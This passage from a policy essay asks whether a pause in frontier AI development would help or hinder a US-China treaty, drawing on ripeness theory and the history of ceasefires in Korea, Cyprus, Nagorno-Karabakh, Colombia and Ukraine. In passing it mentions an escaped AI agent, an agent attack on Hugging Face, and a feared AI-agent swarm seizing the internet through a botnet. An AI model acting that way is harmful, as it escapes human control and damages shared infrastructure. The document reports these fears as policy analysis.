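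The Chinese account is much less detailed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), drawing on the official news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for human control of AI. It does not mention a military understanding. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary has no specific limits on military systems either. The ministry does say Trump wants to cooperate on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports no agreed safety mechanism in the ministry's account.

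Xi may have agreed in conversation to everything Bessent described, but China has not publicly accepted a duty that the United States could later accuse it of breaking. Even on the American account, the governments would have to decide which military actions are "major" and how much a person has to do. A commander might have to approve each strike, or approving the whole operation might be enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

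An older agreement is better documented. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this and an official Chinese summary repeated it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Shenzhen understanding covers a wider range of decisions, but so far only one side has reported it. Neither would restrict AI development, so a country could keep both promises while training the largest model it could afford.

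Trump's position had nevertheless moved. In September he wanted no new guardrails, and eight weeks later he announced joint ones. On the same trip he still opposed global regulation and told Fox News he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Without a treaty, a president would expect to keep a fast-growing industry, which raises his reservation value. Trump seems willing to discuss restrictions that cost American companies little, but probably not any that would slow them down much.

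The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*, from 4 December, Trump and Xi are expected to hold another one-to-one meeting there, their fourth since May. The governments could use the meeting to publish a common text of the military understanding. That would be a modest step, but it would show whether Beijing accepts Bessent's version.

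### Who can commit each side?

Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, and He Lifeng is his counterpart. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule, which the Commerce Department issued. Bessent can therefore offer Beijing some relief from restrictions he helped create. But Beijing might conclude that he is using the talks to keep relations calm while the restrictions take effect.

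American officials are divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has supported selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump can overrule both, but he has about two years left in office. His party lost heavily in the midterm elections, and Democrats in the new Congress are likely to press for stricter chip controls. A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chinese officials considering limits that would last for decades would want to know what happens after Trump leaves office.

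Xi doesn't face elections or an opposition legislature, and he has more power over Chinese companies than Trump has over American ones. But many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and his government can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Both governments need companies' help to keep any promise they make. To warn the other government of an incident in time, a government needs the company to notice that its model has done something dangerous and report it quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents only after they had happened, so a hotline between capitals would not have stopped them.

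The US government has shown that it can control releases. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to accept a restricted release of GPT-5.6. Controlling development is harder because outsiders may not notice if a company keeps improving a model in private, whereas customers notice at once if they can no longer use it. The government would need inspectors or auditors inside American AI companies before it could assure China that they had slowed down.

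Pruitt's idea of a central coalition is useful here because a leader can commit his country more easily if enough people behind him want the same thing. The American side of such a coalition has begun to form. It includes employees and executives at the leading companies, and at least one China hawk, the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris. According to NonZero, he argues that the United States can safely be cautious about releasing models only if China can't exploit the delay. The two ways he sees to ensure that are an enforceable treaty and a campaign, short of war, to disrupt Chinese AI. He admits that a treaty would be "very hard" to verify but thinks it will have to be considered.

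Harris's reasoning resembles the perception of deadlock that Zartman looks for. But Harris has a second option, and he isn't in government. The president and the treasury secretary, who would have to lead the coalition, still talk about winning. There is little public sign of a comparable group in China asking for slower development, although Chinese officials who held that view might not say so openly.

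### A verdict on each element

Whether the parties are ready depends heavily on what they would be negotiating about.

| Element | Talks about incidents | Talks about limiting development |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, but mild for both governments | Mostly feared, and each government has reasons to blame the other |
| Deadlock | Hardly applies, because neither side is trying to win | Absent in Washington, and unproven in Beijing |
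| Inability to bear escalation | Not needed | Absent in Washington; China wants chip controls to stop but is building its own chips |
| Way out | Present in outline | Weak, because Bessent thinks China would refuse and Beijing suspects American motives |
| Leaders able to commit their side | Largely present, if companies report what happens | Doubtful in the United States, stronger in China |

Talks about AI incidents are already under way without a hurting stalemate. They are only weak evidence against Zartman's theory, which concerns parties that have to give up the hope of winning something. A government that agrees to warn its rival about an escaped AI agent gives up very little and may get a useful warning in return. Progress on incidents is also poor evidence that a treaty on AI development is near, because the United States and China could have an excellent hotline in 2030 without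 either giving up the race.

On the public evidence, talks about limiting AI development are not ripe. Most importantly, American leaders have not concluded that a victory worth having is out of reach if they keep competing. Bessent and Trump have given reasons to stay ahead that would still apply if China made a credible offer. They gave these reasons after Bessent's September remark about China, which might suggest that such an offer would be enough. The Chinese government is harder to judge. It may fear American AI more than it admits, or it may talk about human control mainly to make Washington look irresponsible.

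This verdict would be doubtful if an American official with authority over the talks named conditions under which the United States would slow down. It would also be doubtful if China accepted, in a text, a limit on training or on particular capabilities, and not only the principle of human control. Either change could appear in private messages before it appeared in speeches, and outsiders would probably learn of those messages late.

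Each side could also use the incident channel to learn whether the other is serious, as the parties did in the secret contacts that Pruitt studied. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the technical details of the Hugging Face attack and take questions. A frank briefing would embarrass an American company and might reveal something about its methods. Because American officials would have to accept those drawbacks, Beijing would learn more about American intentions from the briefing than from another agreement to keep talking.

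## Do ceasefires and frozen conflicts delay a final settlement?

The United States and China are discussing AI incidents while they continue to compete. Enemies at war also often negotiate while still fighting, and eventually someone proposes a ceasefire. Diplomats and scholars have long disagreed about whether stopping the fighting first brings a settlement closer. Ceasefires are the best-studied cases of parties halting a contest before resolving it, so they are a natural precedent for an AI pause, though perhaps not a close one.

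A ceasefire can affect when the parties settle, whether they go back to war, and how many people die in the meantime. It may improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a hypothetical war kills 10,000 people a year and would end in a treaty after three more years. A ceasefire today would stop the fighting, but the treaty would then take fifteen years, and there would be a 40% chance of a second war that would kill 30,000. The ceasefire would delay the treaty by twelve years and create a risk of another war, but it would also reduce expected deaths from 30,000 to 12,000.

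### How a truce could delay peace

The American strategist Edward Luttwak made the best-known attack on ceasefires in *Give War a Chance* (1999). He argued that war can resolve political conflicts, because eventually one side wins or both are exhausted, and that outsiders prevent this when they stop a war early. The armies use the break to recruit, train and rearm, and the weaker side has no reason to make concessions because the truce protects it from defeat. Luttwak thought the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 might have finished within weeks if the United Nations Security Council had not ordered two ceasefires.

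Luttwak's argument about incentives is more persuasive than his account of history. He condemned the 1995 Dayton agreement for dividing Bosnia into three armed camps that would prepare for the next war. Bosnia is still divided more than thirty years later, but there has been no new war. Not all wars burn themselves out if outsiders leave them alone, either. Those in Sudan and Sri Lanka lasted for decades.

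Suppose a rebel leader expects that waiting a year will get him terms worth 5 units more to him. If he would lose 8 units in a year of fighting, he should settle now. But if a ceasefire reduces that loss to 1 unit, he should wait, even though the government's offer is the same. One party that prefers to wait is enough to delay a settlement, and both can prefer to wait if each expects better terms later.

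*Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025), which compares nine peace processes in civil wars, describes several other ways a truce can hinder a settlement. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, and a truce cuts off that information while both may still be too optimistic. A truce also leaves the government in office but takes away violence, the rebels' main source of leverage. Governments therefore tend to ask for a ceasefire before they make concessions, while rebels tend to ask for the concessions first. Disputes over the order can block the talks altogether.

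Some leaders find a truce more useful than peace. A truce in one region can free an army to fight in another, as in Myanmar, and armed groups can use the quiet to consolidate control of territory or develop illegal businesses. According to Clayton and colleagues, long-term ceasefires like these have occurred in about a third of separatist conflicts since 1989. They keep the violence at a level the leaders can tolerate but leave the dispute unresolved.

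### How a truce could help the talks

A party that wants peace has trouble convincing its enemy, because a party that only wants time to rearm would make the same promises. Holding fire is more convincing, particularly when attacking would have brought an advantage. It also shows whether leaders control their fighters. When the Taliban called a short ceasefire in Afghanistan in February 2020, many observers thought it was meant to show that a fairly decentralised movement could carry out an agreement.

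A truce can also protect talks from events on the battlefield. An atrocity is less likely to wreck the talks if nobody is fighting, and if the front line is fixed, neither side has to revise its demands after every battle. Commanders who meet on a joint commission to deal with violations get used to working together. Public support for the talks may grow, which makes it safer for leaders to soften their positions. But if a truce collapses, the parties may trust each other less than if they had never tried one.

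Whether a ceasefire delays a settlement depends largely on the kind of ceasefire. Clayton and colleagues distinguish three. A "cessation of hostilities" is a bare promise to stop shooting, which one side may make alone. A preliminary ceasefire adds monitoring and is connected to peace talks. A definitive ceasefire includes terms for disarming fighters or merging them into the national army, and is usually part of a peace agreement. We can learn little about delay from an average across all ceasefires, because it would combine holiday truces with the military terms of peace treaties.

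In *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, Clayton and Sticher examined the written ceasefires from civil wars between 1990 and 2019. They argue that a ceasefire's effect depends on both its terms and the bargaining problem the parties were trying to solve. Sticher and Vuković (2021), in *Bargaining in intrastate conflicts*, similarly point out that parties use ceasefires for different aims at different stages of a conflict, and that some of these aims fuel the violence. Copying the terms of a successful ceasefire may therefore achieve little if the parties to the new one have different aims.

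### Peacekeepers and the problem of hard cases

Most of the statistical work on delay concerns peacekeepers, who usually arrive to protect a truce. In *Peacekeeping*, Greig and Diehl describe a "peacekeeping-peacemaking dilemma", where measures that stop the fighting can also undermine a comprehensive peace agreement. They had tested this in a 2005 study of long-running rivalries between states and of civil wars since the Second World War. They generally found fewer attempts at mediation and negotiation, and less success, where peacekeepers were present.

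Comparing conflicts with and without peacekeepers can mislead because the United Nations does not choose conflicts at random. Suppose there are 50 stubborn conflicts and 50 easier ones, and that within ten years the parties settle 20% of the stubborn conflicts and 60% of the easier ones, with or without peacekeepers. The United Nations sends peacekeepers to 40 of the stubborn conflicts and 10 of the easier ones. The parties then settle 14 of the 50 conflicts with peacekeepers (8 stubborn and 6 easier), or 28%, and 26 of the 50 without them (2 stubborn and 24 easier), or 52%. Peacekeeping would seem to cut the chance of a settlement almost in half, although it has no effect.

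Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing conflicts that were equally long and deadly, but they cannot easily measure how much the leaders distrust each other. The bias could also run the other way. If governments sent peacekeepers mainly to places where the parties had already decided to make peace, peacekeeping would seem to produce settlements that would have happened without it.

Jacob Kathman and Michelle Benson found that large deployments of UN troops during civil wars help bring combatants to a negotiated settlement sooner, according to University at Buffalo's *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful* (2019). This seems to contradict Greig and Diehl. But Kathman and Benson count both ceasefires and peace agreements as settlements, so a conflict that quickly reached a ceasefire and then stayed frozen for thirty years would support their conclusion.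 Both pairs could be right if peacekeepers help bring about ceasefires sooner but delay peace agreements.

### Truces that last and truces that fail

The evidence that peacekeepers help to prevent another war is stronger. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, Fortna compared how long peace lasted after civil wars with and without peacekeepers, allowing for where peacekeepers tend to be sent, and concluded that they make peace more stable. Her 2004 book *Peace Time* covers 48 ceasefires in wars between states since 1946, and finds that demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions all reduced the risk of another war. But Fortna measured whether fighting resumed, not whether the parties resolved their dispute, so an armistice that holds for seventy years without a treaty counts as a success.

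Ceasefires between states seem more likely to break down when reached under outside pressure, as Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen found in their 2005 article *Making and Keeping Peace*. In their view, each side learns by fighting what terms it can get, so if outside pressure stops a war too early, at least one side soon thinks it can improve the agreement by force.

Kyle Beardsley found a similar pattern in international crises. Mediation made an agreement and a period of calm more likely, but in the longer run it also made another crisis more likely, especially if the mediator had used threats or rewards. Mediators eventually turn to other matters, and agreements that depended on their involvement lose that support. These findings also have a selection problem, since outsiders probably press hardest where the parties are least willing to stop. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a pause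 one side accepts under pressure will lead to a settlement.

### What the newer ceasefire data add

Since 2022, researchers have had a much larger dataset for studying civil wars, compiled at ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The Conflict Research Society reports that more than 2,000 ceasefires were declared between 1989 and 2020, and that about a third of ongoing civil conflicts have at least one in any given year. With so many ceasefires, most cannot have ended a war.

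Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022), in *Costs and Cover*, used these data to study when ceasefires begin, comparing each pair of opponents with itself over time. They argue that parties are more willing to accept a ceasefire when the conflict is hurting them more, for example because the violence is intense. Ripeness theory predicts that such fighting also makes parties more willing to negotiate. If intense violence leads to both ceasefires and serious talks, the two will tend to occur together even if ceasefires do nothing for the talks, which makes the effect of ceasefires harder to estimate.

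*Examining why parties in conflict cease fighting* (2022), a summary of research from the same project, provides the closest thing to a measured delay. If ceasefires early in a conflict fail, it takes about four years on average before another becomes more likely. A new head of government also raises the chance of a ceasefire, but only for about a year. The four years are the delay before the next ceasefire, and a settlement may take longer still. Conflicts in which the first truce failed were probably harder to resolve from the start, so the failure may not explain the whole delay.

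None of these studies isolates the effect of a ceasefire on the date of a political settlement. *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier research on ceasefires in civil wars consisted largely of case studies and practical guidance. Case studies are weaker evidence of average effects, but they show who gained by waiting and what each side did with the time.

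### Korea since 1953 and Cyprus since 1974

Armistice talks in Korea began in July 1951, after the front had mostly stopped moving. The armies fought for two more years while the negotiators argued, mostly over whether prisoners should be sent home against their will. The armistice of July 1953 recommended a political conference within three months. The conference met in Geneva in April 1954 and ended its talks on Korea in June without an agreement, and there is still no peace treaty.

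Korea is a difficult case for the view that fighting during talks will produce a full settlement. By 1953 the war had killed perhaps two or three million people, and neither side could expect to win without a much larger war. Yet this pressure produced only an armistice. The dispute was over which government should rule the whole country, which left little room for compromise. Each government also had a powerful ally and could survive indefinitely in its own half of the peninsula.

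The 1953 Korean armistice may have delayed reunification, but the realistic alternative was probably more fighting along the same line. The armistice has prevented a second war on that scale for over seventy years, during which South Korea became rich. For most South Koreans, these benefits far outweigh any delay to a treaty.

The frozen conflict in Cyprus has been easier to live with. In 1974 Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the military government in Greece, and took more than a third of the island before a ceasefire in August. UN peacekeepers, who had been on the island since 1964, have patrolled a buffer zone between the two communities since the ceasefire. The two communities' leaders agreed in 1977 to seek a federation. In a referendum in April 2004, 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted for the UN's plan for a federation, but 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against it.

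The timing of that vote shows how waiting can become easier for one side. The Republic of Cyprus, which the Greek Cypriots control, was due to join the European Union a week later, whatever the result. The Greek Cypriots would lose little in the short term by voting "no", and they would have a veto inside the European Union that might get them better terms from Turkey. Their reservation value, the least they would accept in a deal, had therefore risen just before they had to decide. The Turkish Cypriots, whose state only Turkey recognises, had more to gain from the plan and voted for it.

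People who lost their homes in Cyprus in 1974 have suffered much of the harm from the deadlock, but very few people have died in fighting since. The peacekeepers have probably helped to prevent a war, which has also made it easier for politicians to live without an agreement. This is close to what Greig and Diehl describe. Withdrawing the peacekeepers would not necessarily have produced a federation, and might have produced another war.

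### Nagorno-Karabakh, 1994 to 2023

The ceasefire of May 1994 followed the heavy combat that Mooradian and Druckman studied. It left Armenian forces in control of Nagorno-Karabakh and much of the surrounding territory, from which hundreds of thousands of Azerbaijanis had fled. No peacekeepers separated the armies. Russia, the United States and France then led talks for more than two decades without reaching a settlement.

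The Armenian side held the land, so a compromise meant giving some of it back. Armenia's first president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, argued in 1997 that his country should accept such a compromise because its position would only get worse. His ministers opposed him, and he resigned a few months later. Azerbaijan was earning large sums from oil and spending them on weapons. By about 2011, its military budget was larger than Armenia's entire state budget.

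Azerbaijan attacked in the autumn of 2020 and in 44 days recovered the surrounding territory and part of Karabakh itself. Russia brokered a truce and sent about 2,000 peacekeepers. The peacekeepers did not stop Azerbaijan from taking the rest of Karabakh in a one-day offensive in September 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, then fled. Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled the text of a peace treaty in Washington in August 2025.

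Of the four cases, this is the best evidence for Luttwak's argument. The losing side rearmed during the ceasefire, the winning side saw no need to concede, and the dispute ended by force. The ceasefire still saved many lives. Another year of the earlier war at its 1993–94 pace would have killed some 7,500 people, while the war of 2020, which the ceasefire postponed by 26 years, killed about 7,000.

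### Colombia, 2012 to 2016

Colombia's government and the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, had been at war for about fifty years when they began secret talks in 2012. President Juan Manuel Santos would not agree to a bilateral ceasefire. He feared that it would give the guerrillas a reason "to prolong negotiations eternally", and he did not want to be remembered as another naive president. During earlier negotiations, between 1998 and 2002, the government had kept its forces out of the Caguán region, and it believed the FARC had used this refuge to buy arms, traffic drugs and kidnap people.

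The two delegations in the Colombian peace talks agreed that events on the battlefield would not affect the negotiations, according to a chapter by Clayton and colleagues that a participant in the talks co-wrote. The FARC killed 17 soldiers shortly before one exploratory round and the army killed 36 guerrillas shortly before the next, but neither delegation brought up its side's deaths.

This became harder once the talks were public. Many Colombians could not understand why the government was negotiating with people who were still attacking its soldiers. Santos suspended the talks when the FARC kidnapped a general. In April 2015 guerrillas killed a group of sleeping soldiers, and the next meetings were extremely tense. An army offensive in May killed dozens of guerrillas, including two who had taken part in the negotiations.

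The FARC had meanwhile declared several ceasefires of its own. Its units withdrew to areas they controlled and avoided combat, which was risky because the army did not have to do the same. The FARC hoped to win over the public and press the government into a bilateral truce. The guerrillas' compliance also showed the government that their leaders could make them carry out an eventual agreement.

In July 2015 the two sides agreed to reduce the fighting. Officially the government only suspended air strikes, but combat almost stopped because no one wanted to be the last casualty of the war. Negotiators then had more time to work out the details of disarmament, and the parties finished the agreement the following year, although military leaders had warned that less pressure would slow the talks. The parties had settled the main outlines by the time the fighting eased, so the guerrillas had much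 less to gain by stalling than they would have had in 2012.

Colombia shows that parties can reach a settlement without an early ceasefire, but it is weaker evidence that Santos was right to refuse one. The FARC's leaders still believe that a bilateral ceasefire at the start would have been better. That can't be tested, but an earlier truce might have saved some of the people killed in the fighting. The last year of the talks, when the fighting had nearly stopped, suggests that the effect of a lull depends on how far negotiations have progressed.

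| Conflict | Fighting during the main talks | Political settlement | Return to large-scale war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes, until the armistice of 1953 | None | No |
| Cyprus | Almost none after 1974 | None | No |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Clashes after 1994 | None before Azerbaijan retook the region | Yes, in 2020 |
| Colombia | Yes, but much less from July 2015 | Yes, in 2016 | Not with the FARC as a whole |

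Early ceasefires have also led to settlements. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) describes how a truce limited to Sudan's Nuba Mountains helped to revive the stalled talks between North and South. The parties signed a comprehensive agreement in 2005. In the Philippines, the government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front agreed to a ceasefire very early, and their talks also succeeded, but took nearly two decades. The ceasefire may have caused the delay that Santos feared, or such a dispute may take that long to settle when fewer people are dying.

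### Ceasefire or settlement first in Ukraine

During the war in Ukraine, the two sides disagreed publicly about whether a ceasefire should come before a settlement. In March 2025 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, supported it in principle but wanted any truce to address what he called the root causes of the war. He also asked whether Ukraine would use the thirty days to mobilise and rearm. Ukraine and its European allies replied that serious talks were impossible under bombardment, and that a country unwilling to stop shooting for a month probably did not want peace.

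Trump at first wanted a ceasefire in Ukraine. After meeting Putin in Alaska in August 2025, he said it would be better to go directly to a peace agreement because ceasefires often do not hold. Many do not, but peace agreements also fail, and they take longer to negotiate.

Each side's preferred order suited its military position. Russian forces were slowly advancing, so a truce would have taken away Moscow's main means of pressure. Ukraine was losing ground and would have kept more territory under an early truce. Clayton and colleagues found the same pattern in the civil wars they studied, where the stronger side usually decided whether fighting would continue during talks. In Colombia this was the government, and in El Salvador it was the guerrillas, who had the military initiative. A party's opinion on whether ceasefires delay peace is weak evidence that they do or don't, because it usually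 depends on whether that party is winning.

Both sides also had the Minsk agreements in mind, the ceasefires of September 2014 and February 2015 in eastern Ukraine. These greatly reduced the killing but did not end it. Talks on the political terms then stalled over another question of order. Ukraine wanted control of its border before it held elections in the separatist areas, while Russia wanted the elections first. Neither changed its mind, and seven years after the second ceasefire Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Each government has since accused the other of using the truce to arm itself, and both accusations are largely true.

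### The trade truce between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had an economic truce since Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Each suspended some of its economic measures against the other for a year, including new Chinese controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027.

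The suspicion that Beijing uses the truce to prolong the talks resembles Santos's fear about the FARC. China would keep its access to the American market, avoid higher tariffs, and gain time to develop its own chips without making the larger concessions that Washington wants. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) lends this some support. According to Bessent, China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm products. A government that wanted to preserve a truce with as few concessions as possible might fulfil its most visible promise and neglect another.

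China also welcomed the extension. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that Beijing thought the extension would create a stable environment for economic cooperation. China could have said this whether it was stalling or negotiating in good faith, so the statement is not evidence of either.

Other facts fit the suspicion of stalling less well. A party that wanted to stall would prefer a long extension, and this one lasted only two months. Washington was also content to wait. Bessent wanted to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but he did not promise one by January and was open to continuing the truce. The talks also produced an agreement to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, a working group on agriculture, and American coal sales for 2027 and 2028. Law360's *US, China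 Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says* reports that some goods would get preferential tariffs while the broader negotiations continued.

The contest over access to chips, the part that matters most for AI, also continued during the truce, when Washington issued its November rule on rented chips. If Beijing is stalling, its AI companies remain short of chips and face tightening restrictions while it waits. The United States also gains from waiting because it can look for rare earths elsewhere. The truce makes it easier for both governments to put off a broad agreement, and there is no good evidence that China is delaying more than the United States.

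An offer would be a clearer test. If Washington proposed terms that Beijing had previously asked for, and Beijing sought only another renewal, the suspicion would be much stronger. The same test would work with the roles reversed. It would not settle the question for AI, because the governments are conducting the AI dialogue separately and a country can want more trade without wanting limits on its models.

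### When stopping the fighting stalls peace

Clayton and colleagues divide peace processes according to whether the parties share an interest in stopping the violence and whether they share one in advancing the political talks. If they share only the first, a ceasefire contains the conflict without resolving it. But these parties might not have settled if they had kept fighting, either. A ceasefire delays a settlement only if more fighting would have led a party to accept terms that it rejects while the ceasefire holds.

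The claim that ceasefires delay a final settlement is most plausible when the truce gives one side nearly everything it was fighting for. In 1994 the Armenians in Karabakh needed only to keep the territory they held, and a treaty would have required them to give some of it up. The risk of delay is greater if the leaders can live comfortably with the deadlock, as they could in Cyprus.

A change in relative strength can also prevent a settlement. A side that expects to be stronger in ten years has a reason to refuse today's terms, and its opponent may be slow to admit that its own position is weakening. If both expect to become stronger, no terms will satisfy them. This problem is less likely to arise during a truce between parties whose strength is stable, though the truce may still last indefinitely without a settlement, as in Korea.

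Outside pressure can produce a truce that neither side intends to keep. In Darfur, the British and American governments set deadlines to push the parties first into a ceasefire and then into a peace agreement. The parties signed without any real interest in carrying out the terms. Pressure worked better in Sudan's war between North and South, where American influence helped bring about a truce in the Nuba Mountains that both sides already wanted. The mediator then shielded the negotiators from foreign governments that wanted them to settle the main issues before they were ready.

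## What would a pause do to the pressure to negotiate?

War hurts both sides, so a ceasefire usually brings relief to both. Competition in frontier AI frightens governments, but it also earns companies money and lets each government hope for an advantage. A pause would reduce both the danger and the benefits. By Zartman's logic, it would weaken the pressure to negotiate only if the governments felt the relief more than the loss.

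### How an AI pause differs from a ceasefire

Armies often use a truce to rearm. A ban on training stronger models would block one way for AI companies to do the same, but they could still buy chips, collect data and improve their algorithms unless the ban covered these too. They would then resume training from a stronger position than when they stopped.

Cheating on an AI pause would be easier to hide than cheating on a ceasefire. People notice shelling, but from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one running a permitted model for customers. A country or company outside the pause could also overtake everyone inside it, whereas armies that stop fighting each other rarely lose to a country that was not in the war.

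As the downsides of a pause grew, its supporters would find it harder to defend than a ceasefire. People can roughly count the lives a ceasefire saves, but nobody would see a disaster that a pause had prevented.

Ceasefires still help show what happens when one side expects to be stronger later. Azerbaijan spent its oil money on weapons during the truce in Nagorno-Karabakh and had good reason to wait. If a pause let either the United States or China gain on the other, the country that was gaining would have a similar reason to wait.

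### What a government gets if it does not sign

Suppose that a government values a treaty at 60 and the race at 50, counting the risk of disaster in both. Its reservation value is 50, so it gains 10 by signing. A pause can change either number, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Value without a treaty | Value of the treaty | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 | 60 | 10 |
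| Comfortable pause | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| Comfortable pause, used to develop better inspections | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| Costly pause that the government cannot leave | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Costly pause that the government can leave | 50 | 60 | 10 |

A pause weakens the pressure to negotiate only if it leaves governments better off without a treaty than they were while racing. Such a pause raises a government's reservation value, which is how well it does without a treaty, and leaves it with little to gain from signing. If a pause leaves a government worse off than racing did, its reservation value falls and the pressure to sign grows.

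The last row shows that a painful pause can do only limited good. A government that can leave the pause whenever it likes can still go back to racing, so its reservation value stays at 50 however much the pause hurts. It would probably respond by letting its companies train again.

### Fear of the next models

Fear of AI has already helped bring the American and Chinese governments to talk. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that the incoming Trump team then showed little interest in continuing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both governments, and they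 quietly discussed reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says AI is at the top of the September summit's agenda because of concern about catastrophe.

If Anthropic had paused before training Mythos, the two governments would probably have taken longer to start talking. A pause now would leave Mythos and its competitors in use, so it would mainly reduce fear of their successors, but that is a large part of the fear. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This resembles the precipice, or impending catastrophe, that Zartman thinks pushes parties into talks, and a pause would make it less imminent.

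So far, however, the talks have produced only a channel for incidents, a dialogue and, by the American account, the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, none of which limits AI development. Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and that cooperation on its most dangerous risks had a better chance. Talks on limiting development have not begun, so a pause could not interrupt them and could only make the next AI scare less likely to start them.

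A pause can also add to the fear, because a company that gives up income by stopping training provides officials with better evidence of danger than one that publishes a warning and keeps training.

### Lost income

American AI companies are already under some financial strain. According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the largest data centre owners have issued more than $350 billion in bonds this year, and investors charge more interest on AI-linked debt than on other investment-grade debt. Cheap Chinese models are also taking customers. American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives users access to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to nearly 30% in a year. If American companies paused alone, cheaper models would catch up with theirs and make it harder for them to charge high prices.

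Some people expect a joint slowdown to hurt much less. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit data centre construction. It argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so AI companies could spend less while their revenue caught up. It still predicts that the stock market would fall. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is even more optimistic. In the July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the economy could double every year even under the slowdown he proposes. If he is right, a slowdown might hurt so little that governments would be in no hurry to replace a temporary arrangement with a permanent one.

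If a pause did prove expensive, companies and investors would ask to resume training, since that would be the quickest way to stop their losses. Those losses would help a treaty only if training couldn't resume without one. Finke's five-year freeze comes close to this, but the parties could also recover the income by letting the freeze expire without a new agreement.

### Hopes of winning

According to *Инструмент не для всех*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Bessent said in May that the United States could seek agreements with China on AI because American companies were winning. Ripeness theory implies the opposite, that a side which hopes to win will avoid talks. But Bessent was describing a protocol to keep non-state groups from misusing AI models, which would not require the United States to give up its lead.

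A halt by the United States alone would require that. If China kept its present pace, it would close a seven-month gap in seven months and be five months ahead after a year. It would probably take longer, because Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models and would soon have nothing newer to copy. thezvi also doubts that China would push the frontier much further once it caught up.

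Equality might produce a stalemate if American officials stopped expecting to win and Chinese officials saw no way to get ahead. At first, though, China would be catching up, and a government whose position is improving has a reason to put off concessions. The idle American chips should limit Beijing's hopes, because American companies, with about sixteen times as much computing power, could restart and probably regain their lead. Washington could therefore announce that it would end its halt unless China joined by a certain date.

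A joint halt would freeze the gap between the United States and China. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would not sacrifice the American lead, but China might refuse for the same reason. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. China also has reason to expect its position to improve. According to The Brussels Times, it is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States and may find it easier to connect data centres to the grid.

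Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions if China will not agree. The threat would add pressure to replace what a pause had relieved, but it could also backfire. Pressure seems to have made Iran and Iraq more stubborn, and Chinese officials already believe that Washington wants to hold their country back.

### Restraint that the other side returns

In September Bessent ruled out a pause because he thought China would not join one. If the United States stopped something valuable and China did the same, that objection would no longer apply, and both governments would have some evidence of a way out.

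American companies have already copied one another's restraint on a small scale. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman announced that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed an accord that, Amodei notes, advocated similar steps.

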